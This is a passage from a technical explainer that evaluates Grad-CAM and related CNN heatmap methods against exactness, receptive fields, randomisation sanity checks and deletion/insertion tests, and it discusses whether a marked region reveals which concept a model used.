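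Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both with the ResNet variant. It was also above 2 for birds and cats in both networks. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because the reference map was the HiResCAM formula itself. The measurements do show that the two methods' maps differ in trained networks, and that the size of the difference varies a lot between classes.

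The two heatmaps also tend to differ in the same ways. Draelos and Carin randomly selected 250 image-class pairs and showed the two heatmaps for each pair, side by side and unlabelled, to workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers judged which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which was more focused on the named object, or whether the two were equal. Five workers answered each question about every pair, for a total of 3,750 judgements from 42 people.

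For 16 of the 20 classes, the workers more often said that Grad-CAM's highlight was bigger. For dogs, 71% of the answers chose Grad-CAM and 14% chose HiResCAM. For potted plants, 22% chose Grad-CAM and 68% chose HiResCAM. In one photograph, Grad-CAM marked only the plant, while HiResCAM also marked other parts of the picture that had raised the score for "potted plant". Grad-CAM's highlights seemed smoother or rounder to the workers for all 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. The workers were judging plausibility, and they preferred Grad-CAM, the less faithful method.

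Draelos and Carin traced one example channel by channel. Averaging had given more influence to some channels that happened to cover more of the object, so the marked area grew beyond the positions that had raised the score. Overall, Grad-CAM's maps also matched the outlines of objects slightly better than HiResCAM's, which is useful for drawing outlines but does not test faithfulness. With the DenseNet variant, however, HiResCAM matched the outlines of aeroplanes and birds better, and those were the two classes for which Grad-CAM was furthest from the exact map. Averaging therefore does not seem to always spread the heat towards the object.

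In two chest scans from the same paper, the network had detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might have rejected the model for relying on the wrong organ. An unfaithful heatmap can therefore make a sound model look faulty, as well as the reverse, though two selected examples don't show how common this is.

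### A network that cannot use part of the picture

These comparisons are convincing only to someone who accepts the HiResCAM formula as the reference. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested heatmaps without relying on that formula. They built networks in which part of the image cannot affect the score, so any heat over that part is wrong, whichever formula produced it.

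Grad-CAM can mark places that have no effect on the score, according to a theorem about a small network with random weights. The network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, so nothing there reaches the score. The filter values and the other weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. If there are more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive at every position where the image under the filter is not completely black, including positions in the lower half. The guaranteed minimum increases with the number of filters and the strength of the pixels.

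"Expected" here means averaged over many random networks, so the theorem is weaker than it sounds. In such a network, a channel's Grad-CAM weight is as likely to be negative as positive, and so is the weighted sum at any position. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average must be positive. A given position in the lower half would have no heat in about half of the random networks. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM can put heat in an unused area, but not that it will do so for a trained network.

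Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that random weights are the main limitation, and they also trained a realistic network. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, so that its fully connected layers receive a 14 by 14 grid of positions. In the first of these layers, they held all the weights from the bottom 9 rows of the grid at zero throughout training, so the network could use only the top 5 rows. They traced the connections back to the image and found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the picture, could not affect any class score.

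The masked network still classified images well. The researchers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its top five predictions included the correct class for 87.0% of the validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the images, compared with 71.5% without the mask. The researchers suspect the loss was small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

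They then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the unseen strip and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The join is visible, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make more natural pictures of one animal above another, then cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the strip.

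For every heatmap $\Lambda$, enlarged to the size of the image, they calculated how much of its strength lay in the strip:

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{strip}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared values. A faithful map scores 0. A map with the same heat everywhere would score about 0.49, the square root of 54/224. The table gives the average scores multiplied by 100. It includes two methods not yet described. Opti-CAM searches for the channel weights that make the masked image score highest, and Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern of variation across the feature maps without referring to a class.

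| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method except HiResCAM highlighted areas where the network could not have found any evidence. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM do not use gradients, yet they did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. The common cause is therefore that these methods give each channel a single weight, however they calculate it. A channel that responds to fur gets a high weight because of the upper animal, and the same weight also highlights the fur of the lower one.

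Because the formula squares the values, a score of 22.7 means only about 5% of the squared heat was in the strip. Grad-CAM's scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX. Both sets of images are designed to provoke the error, with the strip always containing an animal of the class that the network detects above it. With plain grass in the strip, the leak would probably be smaller. The experiment shows that the error occurs in an accurate trained network, but it does not measure how often the error occurs in ordinary photographs.

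HiResCAM's zero again follows from the method's construction, though for a different reason than before. The proof that HiResCAM divides the score exactly does not apply here, because the masked network has three fully connected layers. But a position with no connection to the output always has a gradient of zero, and HiResCAM multiplies each response by its gradient, so the result there is zero. HiResCAM therefore never marks a disconnected position, even in networks where it gets the proportions among the connected ones wrong.

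Two of the three researchers, Taimeskhanov and Garreau, have since examined three common requirements for any method that divides a model's output among its inputs (*Feature Attribution from First Principles*, 2025). The shares should add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input. An input that never affects the output should get zero. The explanation of a sum of two models should be the sum of their explanations. They prove that, for a smooth model, any method that meets all three requirements gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on how much the model curves.

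A linear model has no curvature, so it has no remainder. When the inputs are the values in the last feature maps, a single linear layer follows them, and the baseline is zero everywhere, the only attribution that meets the requirements is the set of products that HiResCAM adds up. Grad-CAM breaks the second requirement in the 2-by-2 example, where it assigns heat to a value that never affects the score. However, Taimeskhanov and Garreau don't treat their result as a recommendation. They consider the requirements too restrictive for models in general, and they worry that every method that meets them may share the known faults of multiplying gradients by inputs, such as a tendency to pick out edges.

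### Networks that average before they classify

Many standard CNNs do not have the averaging problem. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet in their usual form average each feature map and then apply one linear layer, which is the design that CAM requires. The average weights all positions equally, so these networks cannot count a round outline in the upper left while ignoring one in the lower right. As in the earlier comparison with CAM, the gradient is the same at every position of a channel, so averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce identical heatmaps for these networks, and HiResCAM's guarantee also holds for Grad-CAM.

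Draelos and Carin prove this themselves, which is why they altered the final layers of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 before their experiments. With the original layers, Grad-CAM's distance from the exact map would have been zero for every class. The distances of 0.63 to 3.03 therefore come from networks that were changed so that the two methods could differ. The objection still applies to VGG-16, AlexNet and other networks with fully connected layers on top of the grid, because they treat positions differently. But the results are not evidence against a Grad-CAM map from the last layer of a standard ResNet.

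The theorem about random networks has the same limitation. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend its single linear layer by observing that this has been the dominant design since ResNet. But ResNet averages the feature maps before that layer, unlike the network in the theorem. Averaging leaves no separate weights for the lower half to set to zero. The researchers leave an extension to ResNet-like networks for future work.

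The exemption depends on choosing the right layer. Cai notes that the layer just before the network's averaging step is usually not the last convolutional layer, because a normalisation layer and a ReLU come between them. A ReLU has a gradient of zero wherever its input was negative, so the gradients at the convolutional layer vary with position again. Cai measured the effect on ResNet-18 by darkening the marked pixels in 50,000 photographs and recording the average fall in the network's confidence. Just before the averaging step, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM are the same method, and the fall was 51.9%. At the last convolutional layer, it was 51.1% for Grad-CAM, 49.4% for HiResCAM and 31.5% for XGrad-CAM. A user can check whether the exemption holds by seeing whether the gradients are constant across each channel. If they are, Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging them.

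That check shows only that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. If a network averages its feature maps and then applies several fully connected layers, the gradients are still constant across each channel, because the later layers receive only the averages. The two heatmaps are then identical, but neither divides the score exactly among locations.

Sahar and colleagues still list averaged gradients among the limitations that existing methods share. They object that these methods often fail to distinguish a channel with a sharp local response from one with a diffuse response. This is hardly a fault in the explanation if the network averages its last feature maps, because the linear layer receives only the average of each channel and cannot distinguish the two either.

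Averaging the gradients may also help in networks that are not exempt. Cai notes that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the picture, so averaging might remove more noise than information. On VGG-16, darkening the pixels that Grad-CAM marked reduced the network's confidence by 38.7%, compared with 35.7% for HiResCAM. Keeping only the marked pixels also preserved more confidence with Grad-CAM. This is some evidence, though not strong, that HiResCAM, which is exact for networks with one fully connected layer, is not necessarily better for networks with three, such as VGG-16. Cai warns that such scores can mislead, because a fake method that marks nearly every pixel does almost perfectly on several of them.

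### A position is not a patch of pixels

Even an exact map of the last convolutional layer shows only which positions in the layer's grid the model used. Stretching the grid over the photograph assumes that each position represents the pixels underneath it. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable because CNNs typically preserve spatial relationships, but the networks preserve only the rough layout.

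The receptive field of a position is the set of pixels that can affect it. In VGG-16, each 3-by-3 convolution widens the field by twice the current spacing between positions, measured in pixels. Each 2-by-2 pooling layer widens it by the spacing once, then doubles the spacing. The field starts at one pixel and grows to 5 pixels wide before the first pooling layer, 14 before the second, 40 before the third, 92 before the fourth and 196 at the last convolutional layer. A position near the centre can therefore be affected by 196 by 196 pixels, about three quarters of a 224-by-224 photograph, although its square in the heatmap is only 16 pixels wide.

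This explains why masking 9 of the 14 rows in VGG-16's grid, or 64%, stops the network from using only 24% of the image. The fifth row, the lowest that the network can still use, has its centre 72 pixels from the top of the photograph. Its receptive field extends another 98 pixels down, to pixel row 170, so the network loses only the 54 pixel rows below that.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that HiResCAM leaves the bottom 61% of the enlarged map blank. This blank area includes a band of 82 pixel rows, more than a third of the picture, that can affect the network's score. HiResCAM correctly shows that the score doesn't pass through the grid positions in this band, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the network ignored the pixels there. The band also makes Grad-CAM's error harder to measure. Grad-CAM's heat there lies on grid positions that the network cannot use, but over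 pixels that it can, and the score $\mu$ doesn't count this heat as a mistake.

*Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) gives a simpler case, a CNN with a receptive field of 200 pixels and a spacing of 8. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, it has

$$\left\lfloor \frac{224 - 200}{8} \right\rfloor + 1 = 4$$

positions in each direction. Stretching the grid in the usual way would display the upper left position as a square 56 pixels wide. Its true patch is 200 pixels wide and reaches almost to the opposite corner, and it shares all but 8 columns with the patch of its neighbour. Here at least the patches are known exactly. Most CNNs add a border of zeros around their grids to keep them from shrinking, a step called padding, and the paper notes that this destroys the exact correspondence between positions and patches.

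The full receptive field overstates the problem somewhat, because not all its pixels matter equally. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) draws on earlier work which found that the pixels' influence roughly follows a two-dimensional bell curve, strongest at the centre and fading outwards. A hot position is thus a reasonable guide to the middle of the area it draws on. Ordinary interpolation enlarges the map by blending only neighbouring positions, so it ignores the influence of pixels further away. The paper proposes spreading each position's value over the photograph in the bell shape instead. This produces a blurrier heatmap, which better reflects how little information about location the grid contains.

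Pixels outside a marked area can still have a considerable effect. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, studied classifiers that compare each position in a late layer's grid with stored examples of object parts, such as a bird's wing. These classifiers stretch the grid over the photograph, as Grad-CAM does, and draw a box around the best match. The researchers kept every pixel inside the box unchanged and searched for small changes outside it that would weaken the match. In one example, the match lost 75% of its strength, and in another the box moved to a different part of the picture. Because the search looks for the most damaging changes, it shows how much the outside pixels can matter but doesn't measure their effect in the original photograph.

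Networks that average their feature maps also have this problem, because the layers below the grid determine the receptive field and the averaging comes afterward. For the boat classifier that relies on water, a position over the hull may be hot because of the water on either side. A CAM or HiResCAM map of a standard ResNet would then show exactly which position raised the score, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the network had used the hull.

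## Tests of heatmaps by localisation, randomisation and removal

Researchers can calculate an exact heatmap for only a few network designs, and only on the grid of the last convolutional layer. For other networks, they test heatmaps indirectly by comparing the map with the object's outline, randomising the network's weights to see whether the map changes, or removing the highlighted pixels to see whether the class score falls. Grad-CAM does well on some of these tests and badly on others, and a good result means something different in each.

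### Overlap with the object

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on the ImageNet localisation task, in which a program has to name the main object in a photograph and draw a box around it. The network, VGG-16, had been trained only on labels. For each class it predicted, the researchers computed the Grad-CAM map, kept the pixels above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch. An answer counted as correct only if the label was right and the box matched the true one well enough. The error rate was 56.51% when the network had one guess per photograph and 46.41% when it had five. Boxes based on pixel gradients had error rates of 61.12% and 51.46%.

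CAM, on the rebuilt and retrained VGG network, had error rates of 57.20% with one guess and 45.14% with five, so Grad-CAM was slightly better with one guess and slightly worse with five. Grad-CAM led with one guess because the original VGG-16 labelled more photographs correctly. The label was right for 69.62% of the photographs, and both the label and Grad-CAM's box were right for 43.49%, so the box was good enough in 62% of the cases where the label was right. For CAM, the figure was 64%.

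In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies on an object of the map's class. Selvaraju and colleagues used a modified version, with GoogLeNet instead of VGG-16. They made a map for each of the network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if the highest value in its map fell below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was not in the picture also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, compared with 60.30% for the earlier method c-MWP.

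The rejection rule makes the game a worse test of faithfulness. Suppose a network predicts "dog" for a picture of a mop because the strands activate channels that respond to fur. A faithful map for "dog" would mark the mop and count as a miss, while a map too weak to reach the threshold would count as a hit, even though the strands led to the prediction.

Draelos and Carin argue that no comparison with the outline of an object can measure faithfulness. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), where $H$ is the marked area and $O$ is the area of the object:

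$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap O|}{|H \cup O|}$$

Suppose a dog covers 50 positions of the grid and the network recognises it from 8 positions over the head. A heatmap that marks exactly those 8 positions gets an overlap score of 8/50, or 0.16, while one that wrongly marks the whole dog scores 1. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a heatmap that marks only the tracks scores 0. High overlap is evidence of a good explanation only if the network uses the whole object and nothing else, and people make heatmaps largely because they can't assume that it does.

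The argument is sound, but Draelos and Carin go too far when they also claim that proof is the only way to know whether a method is faithful. In the experiment with the masked VGG-16, the researchers identified false heat without a proof about the heatmaps, because they knew which part of the image the network could not use.

Once a heatmap is known to be exact, its overlap with the object can be evidence about the network. Draelos and Carin measured an average IoU of about 29% for exact maps, made with HiResCAM, in both of their networks. They infer that the networks made some use of the background. That may be so, but a network that used only the heads of animals would also have a low IoU.

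Comparing heatmaps with human attention has the same weakness, because even a perfect correlation would show only that the maps mark what people find relevant. Selvaraju and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for a network that answers questions about pictures and compared them with records of where people looked to answer the same questions. Over 1,374 question-picture pairs, the rank correlation was 0.136, which is better than chance but weak.

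### A cat with a probability near zero

A Grad-CAM heatmap can locate an object without explaining the network's classification. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 classified it as an airliner. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat, although the network gave that class a probability of only $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$.

This result counts against Grad-CAM as a way to learn how the network reached its answer. A map that stays on the cat whatever the network concludes may reflect the image's content rather than the network's decision. The researchers interpret the result as robustness, which suits someone who wants to find cats.

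A defender of Grad-CAM could reply that it explains the class score before the softmax. Perhaps the score for "airliner" rose enormously and the scores for "tiger cat" and "boxer" stayed where they were, in which case their maps had no reason to change. The published probabilities rule this out. The ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the two scores concerned:

$$\frac{p^a}{p^b} = e^{\,y^a - y^b}$$

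A rise in the score for "airliner" would therefore not have changed the ratio between the probabilities of "tiger cat" and "boxer". In the original photograph, "boxer" was more likely than "tiger cat", with a probability of 0.40. In the altered photograph, "tiger cat" was about 5,900 times more likely than "boxer". The difference between their scores must have shifted by more than 8, so at least one score changed by more than 4. The heatmap for that class still marked the same animal.

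A weaker defence is that the heatmap may correctly show where the remaining support for "tiger cat" came from, however little there was, because rescaling removes information about how strong the evidence was. Painting out the cat in the altered photograph and measuring the score again would test this. Until someone does, the case shows good localisation, but it is unclear whether it is also evidence of faithfulness.

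### Randomising the weights and the labels

A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduces two tests of this requirement.

The parameter test starts with a map from the trained network. The researcher replaces the weights of the top layer with random numbers, makes the map again, and repeats this for each layer below until no learned weights are left. For Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. In another version, the researcher randomises only one layer. Adebayo and colleagues compared each new map with the original by eye and with several measures of similarity, including the rank correlation between pixels and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the two maps patch by patch.

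In the label test, the researcher shuffles the labels of the training pictures, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trains a new network. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and it does no better than chance on new pictures. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the true diagnoses, the maps could not explain anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

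Grad-CAM passed both randomisation tests. Its maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones, and they became more disconnected when the network had learned from shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the parameter test, their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

A small network shows how random weights can produce a convincing picture. Adebayo and colleagues consider a single 3-by-3 filter $w$, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions:

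$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In an even area, such as a clear sky, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active ReLUs changes, and so does the gradient. The resulting map looks like a line drawing of the photograph, although the filter has not been trained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

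This casts doubt on an earlier result in favour of Guided Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown 54 crowdworkers Guided Grad-CAM images from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable by an average of 1.27. The researchers concluded that the images help people to trust the better network. But the workers may have been responding to differences in the networks' architectures, since pictures that ignore the learned weights can still depend on the architecture.

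Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test less clearly than Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion implies. They count it as sensitive to the model's weights, but by SSIM, its maps from the randomised Inception v3 stayed about as close to the original as those of the two methods that failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show why similarity scores are a poor guide here. One factor in the SSIM of two maps $A$ and $B$ is

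$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that printed random dots would therefore appear extremely sensitive to the weights. Methods with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient, benefit from the same effect.

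A faithful map should also stay partly the same. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to remain influential. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in another group of the same size. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the chance that random weights make the strong group's contribution positive but smaller than the weak group's is at most about 3%.

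Their main experiments do not include Grad-CAM, but the argument applies to it. When only the layers above the last convolutional layer are randomised, the feature maps stay the same and only the channel weights change. Wherever no channel responds, the heat is zero whatever the weights are. This may partly explain Grad-CAM's high SSIM.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change with the network. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation of what a network has learned. Swapping the hot and cold areas of every Grad-CAM map would produce maps that highlight the wrong places but change just as much under randomisation, so they would also pass. Grad-CAM passes, yet it marked the strip that the masked VGG-16 could not use.

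The dependence can also fail in the other direction, since it is possible to alter a heatmap without changing the network's prediction.

### Occlusion, deletion and insertion

Removal tests assess faithfulness more directly, because they change the picture and measure the network's response. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of a photograph at a time and recorded how much the class score changed. If a map is faithful, its hottest patches should be those that change the score most when covered. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps and these score changes averaged 0.254, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.208 for CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM.

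Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion somewhat better than competing methods did, but none of them agreed closely. This is weaker than the researchers' conclusion that Grad-CAM is more faithful than all existing methods. Guided Grad-CAM, which later failed the parameter randomisation test, had the highest agreement. CAM did worse than Grad-CAM, although its map divides its own network's score exactly among the grid positions.

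CAM's low figure is less surprising given that covering a patch of pixels differs from removing a position from the grid. The patch affects many positions, and its border adds edges that were not in the photograph. Covering a single patch can also miss evidence that occurs twice. If there is sea on both sides of a boat, a classifier that relies on water may give the same score when only one side is covered.

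Deletion and insertion curves deal with repeated evidence by removing pixels cumulatively. For deletion, the researcher ranks the pixels from hottest to coldest and replaces the hottest few per cent with a neutral fill, such as zero or a blurred copy of the picture. The network then gives a new probability for the class it originally predicted. The researcher replaces the next few per cent, and so on until nothing of the picture is left. The score is the area under the resulting curve:

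$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 p^c\big(x \text{ without its hottest fraction } f\big)\, df$$

With a good map, the deletion test removes the decisive pixels early, so the probability drops quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from the fill alone and restores the hottest pixels first, so a good map gives a large area.

Suppose a picture has four pixels and the probability starts at 0.9. Deleting the pixels one by one in a good order might lower it to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the area under the straight lines joining these values, including the starting 0.9, is 0.25. In the reverse order, the probabilities after each deletion might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, with an area of about 0.68.

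A random pixel order should get the same average score on the deletion and insertion tests if both use the same fill, because deleting a random 30% of the pixels leaves the same kind of picture as restoring a random 70%. If a map's insertion score is hardly higher than its deletion score, its pixel order is therefore about as informative as a random one.

### Opposite results in 2026

Two studies applied these curves to Grad-CAM and got very different results. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) examined networks that classify semiconductor wafers by the pattern of their faulty chips. Each input is a 64 by 64 pixel map showing which chips passed and which failed. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) tested a small CNN that recognises 38 hand signs in photographs.

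The table shows their scores. Jia and colleagues used RISE for comparison. It covers parts of the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that kept the network's confidence high.

| Network | Order of pixels | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, ResNet-18 variant | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.531 |
| Wafers, ResNet-18 variant | RISE | 0.091 | 0.858 |
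| Wafers, DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.501 |
| Wafers, DenseNet-121 | RISE | 0.130 | 0.823 |
| Hand signs, small CNN | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |
| Hand signs, small CNN | Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Hand signs, small CNN | Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

On the wafers, Grad-CAM's insertion and deletion scores were nearly equal, so its ranking of pixels was close to uninformative. For DenseNet-121, the insertion score was slightly lower than the deletion score. RISE's scores show that a much better ranking existed, although the test favours RISE because RISE finds its pixels by setting parts of the image to zero, as the deletion test does.

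The wafer heatmaps also looked wrong. The ResNet variant produced nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and DenseNet-121 usually produced a blob in one of the lower corners. A fixed blob might well pass the parameter test, since its position seems to depend on the network's weights, but it gives almost no information about the individual wafer.

On the hand signs, Grad-CAM clearly outperformed the random order. Ahmed and Syfullah also randomised the last stage of the network and the layers above it, and the maps became nearly uniform. They conclude that the network relies on the marked region as evidence. The results support this, but a random scatter of pixels is a weak baseline. A map that always marked the middle of the picture might outperform it too, if the hands are usually there. When they kept only what Grad-CAM had marked, the network's confidence still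 fell by 53.71% on average. Either the maps had left out evidence that the network needed, or the masking itself disrupted the network.

Grid size probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The hand-sign network has a 14 by 14 grid for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. A standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 shrinks its input by a factor of 32, which leaves 2 by 2 positions for a wafer map. Interpolation blends those four values, so the hottest point can't lie in the centre alone. In one example with a central cluster of faulty chips, the DenseNet-121 map was hottest in the lower left corner, while an occlusion map for the same network marked the centre.

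If the ResNet variant ends in the usual averaging step and a single linear layer, its Grad-CAM map is exact on the four-position grid but still fails the deletion test. The failure would then come from stretching the four positions over 4,096 pixels when each position can draw on the whole wafer. It would be evidence against the displayed heatmap but not against the way Grad-CAM divides the score.

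Deletion scores also depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. Jia and colleagues used zero, the value of the background around a wafer, so deleting a faulty chip removes it completely. When they used a blurred copy instead, the deletion score for Grad-CAM rose from 0.486 to 0.559 with the ResNet variant and from 0.544 to 0.681 with DenseNet-121. The score for a vision transformer, whose map was built from its attention values, rose from 0.221 to 0.693, moving it from best to nearly worst of the four networks tested. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of faults leaves enough of it for the network to recognise.

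Ahmed and Syfullah describe a blurred fill, but their random pixel order scored 0.211 on deletion and 0.605 on insertion. Those scores should have been about equal if both tests used the same fill, so the tests probably used different ones. The low random deletion score also shows that this network loses confidence quickly whichever pixels are removed. Its deletion score of 0.081 is therefore impressive only relative to 0.211, not relative to the wafer networks' scores of about 0.5.

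Some classes have no compact evidence to delete. For wafers without a fault pattern, the average deletion score was 0.719 with the ResNet variant and 0.873 with DenseNet-121. The absence of a pattern presumably distinguishes these wafers, and removing pixels does not create one. For wafers covered almost entirely in faults, the scores were 0.195 and 0.151, which would normally be excellent. The evidence in these wafers is everywhere, so deleting pixels in nearly any order removes some of it early, and a low score is only weak evidence of a good heatmap.

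Every removal test also gives the network images unlike those it was trained on. Binder and colleagues defend these tests as measuring a property of the trained network, but acknowledge that the altered images are partly implausible and that the results depend on the type of alteration. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they replaced the regions the heatmap scored highest with blurred patches, but worse when they randomised the network's weights.

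Jia and colleagues found another reversal when they moved from wafers to photographs of manufactured objects, which the networks had to classify as good or defective. Grad-CAM had a much better deletion score than RISE, 0.413 against 0.886 with the ResNet variant and 0.671 against 0.938 with DenseNet-121. The photographs were 256 pixels wide, which gives these networks an 8 by 8 grid, so the result fits the explanation from grid size. But the networks' earlier training and the task had also changed. All the test photographs showed defective objects, and the networks may still classify a picture with a growing hole as defective, which would keep the deletion score high regardless of what the map had marked.

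The same photographs came with outlines of the true defects. Of the four networks' own maps, the vision transformer's attention maps overlapped these outlines best, with an IoU of 0.244, but had the worst deletion score, 0.770.

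## Whether a marked place shows which concept the model used

People who read a heatmap usually go on to infer which concept the model used from the place it marks. For example, *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* compares Grad-CAM maps of one benign and one malignant skin lesion from four CNNs that classify lesions as benign or malignant. The maps from the best of the four networks seemed to follow the borders of the lesions. Dermatologists also check the border, as part of the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution). The paper infers that the network examines a lesion much as a dermatologist would, and treats this as evidence that the network is reliable.

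Written out, the inference has three steps:

1. The heatmap marks a region, so the model used that region.
2. The region contains concept C, in this case an irregular border.
3. Therefore the model used C.

Step 1 depends on the map, which can be wrong, as it was for the masked VGG-16. Step 2 comes from a person looking at the photograph, not from the network. Step 3 doesn't follow even if the other two are correct, because a region always contains more than one concept. A strip along the edge of a mole contains the mole's outline, its brown color, its contrast with the skin, and perhaps a few hairs. A network that measured only the contrast could produce the same ring on the heatmap as one that measured how ragged the outline was.

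*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) objects to saliency maps in general because knowing where a network looks doesn't tell the user what it does with that part of the image. According to *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025), this is a problem when a person sees one thing in the marked area and the model detects another. Some applied papers acknowledge this limit. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs*, for example, uses Grad-CAM only to check that a network draws on anatomically plausible regions, and warns that this check cannot prove causal use of a feature or rule out shortcuts.

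### Three models with the same heatmap

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) describe a network that has to recognise scenes containing a large cube and a large cylinder. All the large cubes in its training scenes are grey. A heatmap that marks the grey cube does not show whether the network used the cube's colour.

A small calculation shows that even an exact heatmap leaves it open. Suppose that a network averages its last feature maps and applies one linear layer, the design for which Grad-CAM divides the score exactly among the grid positions. It has two channels, one that responds to grey surfaces and one that responds to cubes. A photograph shows a single grey cube, which falls on one position of the grid. Both channels read 3 there and 0 everywhere else. If the linear layer gives the grey channel the weight $w_g$ and the cube channel the weight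 $w_c$, the value of the map at that position is

$$M = 3w_g + 3w_c$$

A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the colour, one with weights (0, 1) uses only the shape, and one with weights (0.5, 0.5) uses both equally. The value is 3 for all three models, so their heatmaps and class scores are identical. The heatmaps are also correct, since each model's whole score comes from the marked position. A more faithful heatmap method would not distinguish the models, because they use the same position and differ only in which concept they use there.

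A model with weights of (2, −1) also gives a value of 3. Being a cube counts against the class in this model, yet its heatmap marks the cube as strongly as the other models' heatmaps do. Because programs rescale a heatmap so that its largest value is 1, any two weights with a positive sum produce the same displayed picture.

A defender of heatmaps can reply that we can use more than one photograph. Two more photographs, one of a red cube and one of a grey sphere, distinguish the models if the grey channel is 0 on the red cube and the cube channel is 0 on the grey sphere. The table gives the map's value at the object, before the ReLU.

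| Weights (grey, cube) | Grey cube | Red cube | Grey sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, −1) | 3 | −3 | 6 |
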